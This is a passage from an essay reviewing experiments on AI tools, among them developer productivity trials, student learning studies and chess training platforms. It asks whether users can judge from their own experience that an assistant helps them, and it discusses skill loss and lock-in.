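The optimistic argument is strong for the first row and gets weaker further down. One request can also belong in several rows. If Dana asks for a formula to split the cost of the school trip, she will know today whether it works, but she won't know whether writing it herself would have been quicker or whether she is getting worse at writing formulas.

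### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

Programming should be a good case for the argument, because programmers can test what the assistant produces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models from early 2025.

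The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Beforehand they expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

The developers noticed bad code. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and other developers usually reviewed the finished work. But they misjudged the time spent on prompting, waiting and correcting, because they never saw the same task done without AI. They forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they were not simply bad at estimating time.

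Even a careful developer could hardly have learned from her own tasks whether AI sped her up or slowed her down. Across all 246 tasks, the margin of error ran from 2 to 39 percent slower. Each developer did about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total, which makes the margin roughly four times as wide (the square root of 16). From those alone, she could not have ruled out that AI made her a third faster or that it doubled her time.

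After the study, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers got significant value from it, and doubt that they kept using it only because they misjudged their speed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person can reasonably accept slower work if it is easier. But these developers thought AI made their work faster as well as easier, so their continued use does not show that they would have accepted the slowdown had they known about it. Researchers could test this by telling each developer the result and seeing who keeps using the tool.

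### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) did not find the same slowdown in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the new recruits, they took 4 percent less time, with a margin from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

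METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because developers avoided the parts of the experiment that required working without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

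Suppose AI cuts 40 percent off half of a developer's 100 tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the true average saving is 20 percent. If she withholds 30 of the tasks where AI helps, the experiment will find:

(20 × 40%) ÷ 70 ≈ 11 percent

As with the deactivation experiments, the more attached people become to a product, the fewer of them will join an experiment that could show whether it helps them.

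Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates that reluctance, since 57 developers did take part, but others passed up $50 an hour to avoid working without AI. Part of the reason may be that METR had paid $150 an hour the first time. It's also unclear whether a reluctant developer is saving 18 hours or has just got used to an easier way of working. One participant compared going without AI to crossing the city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. An Uber is usually faster than walking, but passengers get used to the comfort even when it isn't.

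Other evidence suggests that the tools have improved a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI judges to estimate how long work on OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors submitted more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8 percent of the days they submitted any, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

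How much AI helps can still differ from how much people feel it helps. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed, but their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People can use AI to quickly finish tasks that were barely worth doing, such as building a dashboard nobody needs. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value.

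The median respondent would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, since the question was hypothetical, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and much of the benefit goes to employers. It suggests repeating the question and taking away some people's access for a month, which would make the study a deactivation experiment.

### Better homework, worse exams

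For students, the outcome that matters is what they can do later without help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and others with a version that had teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The table compares both groups with students who practised without AI.

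| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Version that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

Both chatbots seemed to work very well during practice. The exam gave a clear result, but a student who did badly could not see what she would have scored had she practised without a chatbot. Students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where some of the researchers work. They would have had little reason to stop using AI, though the trial did not test whether they continued.

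Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. They also enjoyed the work more, and their average guess at how much AI had raised their scores was close to the actual gain, so for them, wanting to use AI again would have been a fairly good sign that it helped.

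The difference probably comes from how students used the tool. Both groups of undergraduates studied for about the same length of time, and those with AI most often asked it to explain concepts. About 9 percent of those who used AI, or roughly seven people, had it do the work for them. Their first essays received higher marks than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote unaided. The comparison is weak because the group is so small, but the result is consistent with other trials.

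*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found that people did worse after losing access to AI. In the second of its three experiments, 61 percent of those given AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints and 77 percent for people who had never had AI. The three groups had done about equally well on an earlier test, but those with AI chose how to use it. Participants also earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so some may have given up on problems they would have kept working on before a real exam.

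The most worrying result for retention comes from Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*. They studied 318 students learning either Python programming or game theory, some of whom had access to GPT. Willingness to use AI in education rose most clearly among Python students who had copied GPT's answers or hardly used it, a group that gained little or nothing on the exam. Those who had tried problems first or checked the answers learned more, but their willingness hardly changed. Only 54 Python students had GPT, so the pattern is tentative, but if it holds, the students most eager to use AI again may be those who learn least.

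At work, too, people can produce good work with AI without learning much. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a three-month experiment in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafts. When they later worked without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. A law firm that looked only at the drafts would have good reason to keep paying for AI, and would not see that its junior lawyers had gained no lasting skill from it.

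### Knowing about the harm and clicking anyway

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a trial that tracked both use and results for 12 weeks. They recruited more than 200 chess students to practise on a training platform, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Everyone received automatic tips at important moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for more help. Students with the button improved by 30 percent, and those without it by 64 percent. The gap was still there weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

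Students pressed the button about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. A company that tracked only button presses would have called the feature a success. But students with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said using it made the training less rewarding. Total use of the platform was a better guide than use of the feature, which is consistent with the optimistic argument. It was still a slow and incomplete signal, because most of the practice continued, and coaches and cash bonuses encouraged the students to keep playing.

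The students correctly told the researchers that relying on the button would hurt their chess, yet they pressed it more and more. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, adds that when students with the button were asked which kind of training they would want in future, 40 percent chose to have no tips at all, the most common choice. The students wanted less help when they planned ahead than when they faced a hard position, which resembles the demand for time limits on social media.

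The platform as a whole may still have been worth using. Both groups learned more than students who had not taken part, although those students may have been less interested in chess to begin with. Someone could be right to return to the platform even if pressing the button was a mistake, just as many people are right to keep Facebook but use it for too long.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that if resisting temptation takes effort, an AI shortcut can make a person worse off even if she never uses it. Students who resist AI help may therefore be harmed in a way that usage records would not show. The model also allows for the opposite result, in which AI leads people to learn more.

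People also don't always seek help where it would do them the most good. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players mostly asked for AI feedback after they had done well, when it lowered their later performance. They asked less often after failures, when feedback improved their later performance.

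### Advice with no visible error

With personal decisions, users may get no feedback on whether the AI's help worked. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

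People rated the AI's advice 0.89 SD higher in quality than the human advice and rated the AI 0.92 SD more trustworthy. Yet the average donation was £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, differences that could be due to chance. The advice may have helped people feel surer or understand the charity better, but it did not detectably change how much they donated. They would not find out later whether they had given the right amount, so they could keep consulting the AI for years because its advice sounded good. The experiment covered a single conversation and did not test whether people would keep using the AI.

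### Do customers move to better assistants?

Users do move between AI products. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps can use models from many companies. New models gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks. Some took users from rivals, while others mostly brought in new demand, and many apps used several models at once. Those data predate most current models, but Egan and colleagues (2026) also found frequent switching in card payments.

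App developers are well placed to switch to a model that works better, because they can send the same thousand requests to two models and compare the answers. But even they can find quality hard to judge when several companies host the same open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) points out that the actual price and the quality both depend on the host, and that customers have to measure both. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that public data are better for comparing cost and speed than for comparing the quality of answers. A customer who relies on such data may switch to a cheaper or faster service without knowing whether its answers are better.

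Competition also does little to fix a weakness that all the products share. A student who copies answers from ChatGPT will learn no more by copying them from Gemini. If one company offered a version that gave hints, students might choose it, since in Turkey such a version produced the best practice results and avoided the harm. But they would be choosing it for the practice results, so a rival could win them back if it raised those results further by giving away answers.

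Employers could find out whether AI tools help more reliably than individual users can. A firm with 500 programmers can randomly assign tools to them and pool the results, which no single programmer can do. But some employers have tracked use instead. Amazon had a leaderboard for AI use, which it later dropped, and Uber spent its AI budget in four months, according to The Next Web. When a company rewards employees for using AI, their continued use is weak evidence that it works.

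### How AI tools differ from social media

Dana can switch from ChatGPT to a rival without persuading the other parents to switch too. This removes the main reason people stay on a platform they would rather see disappear, although she may still fear falling behind colleagues who use AI. She can also check whether much of what an assistant gives her is correct, whereas a news feed has no correct answer to check against. If she pays for the assistant, the monthly charge gives her a reason to consider whether it is worth the money, though few consumers pay so far.

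Other problems with social media also apply to AI help. The chess students pressed the button more each week, much as people open Facebook without deciding to. Skill loss from AI help, like a slight rise in anxiety from social media, happens too gradually for most people to trace its cause. Users of both judge the benefit mainly by how it feels.

AI tools can also create their own lock-in. Suppose Dana needs 60 minutes to write a monthly report by herself and 50 minutes with an AI assistant. After a year of relying on the assistant, she still needs 50 minutes with it but now needs 80 minutes without it.

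saving in the first month = 60 − 50 = 10 minutes

saving a year later = 80 − 50 = 30 minutes

The assistant is no better than before, but she now loses three times as much by giving it up, so she will ask a higher price to stop and be less likely to leave. The lost skill may not matter much if she never has to work without the assistant, but if she does, she will have become more reluctant to leave as the harm grew. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that programmers experienced with AI also appear to gain more from it partly because they have become slower without it. To find out, researchers would need to track how long the same people take on similar tasks without AI, year after year, which is difficult when people refuse to work without it.
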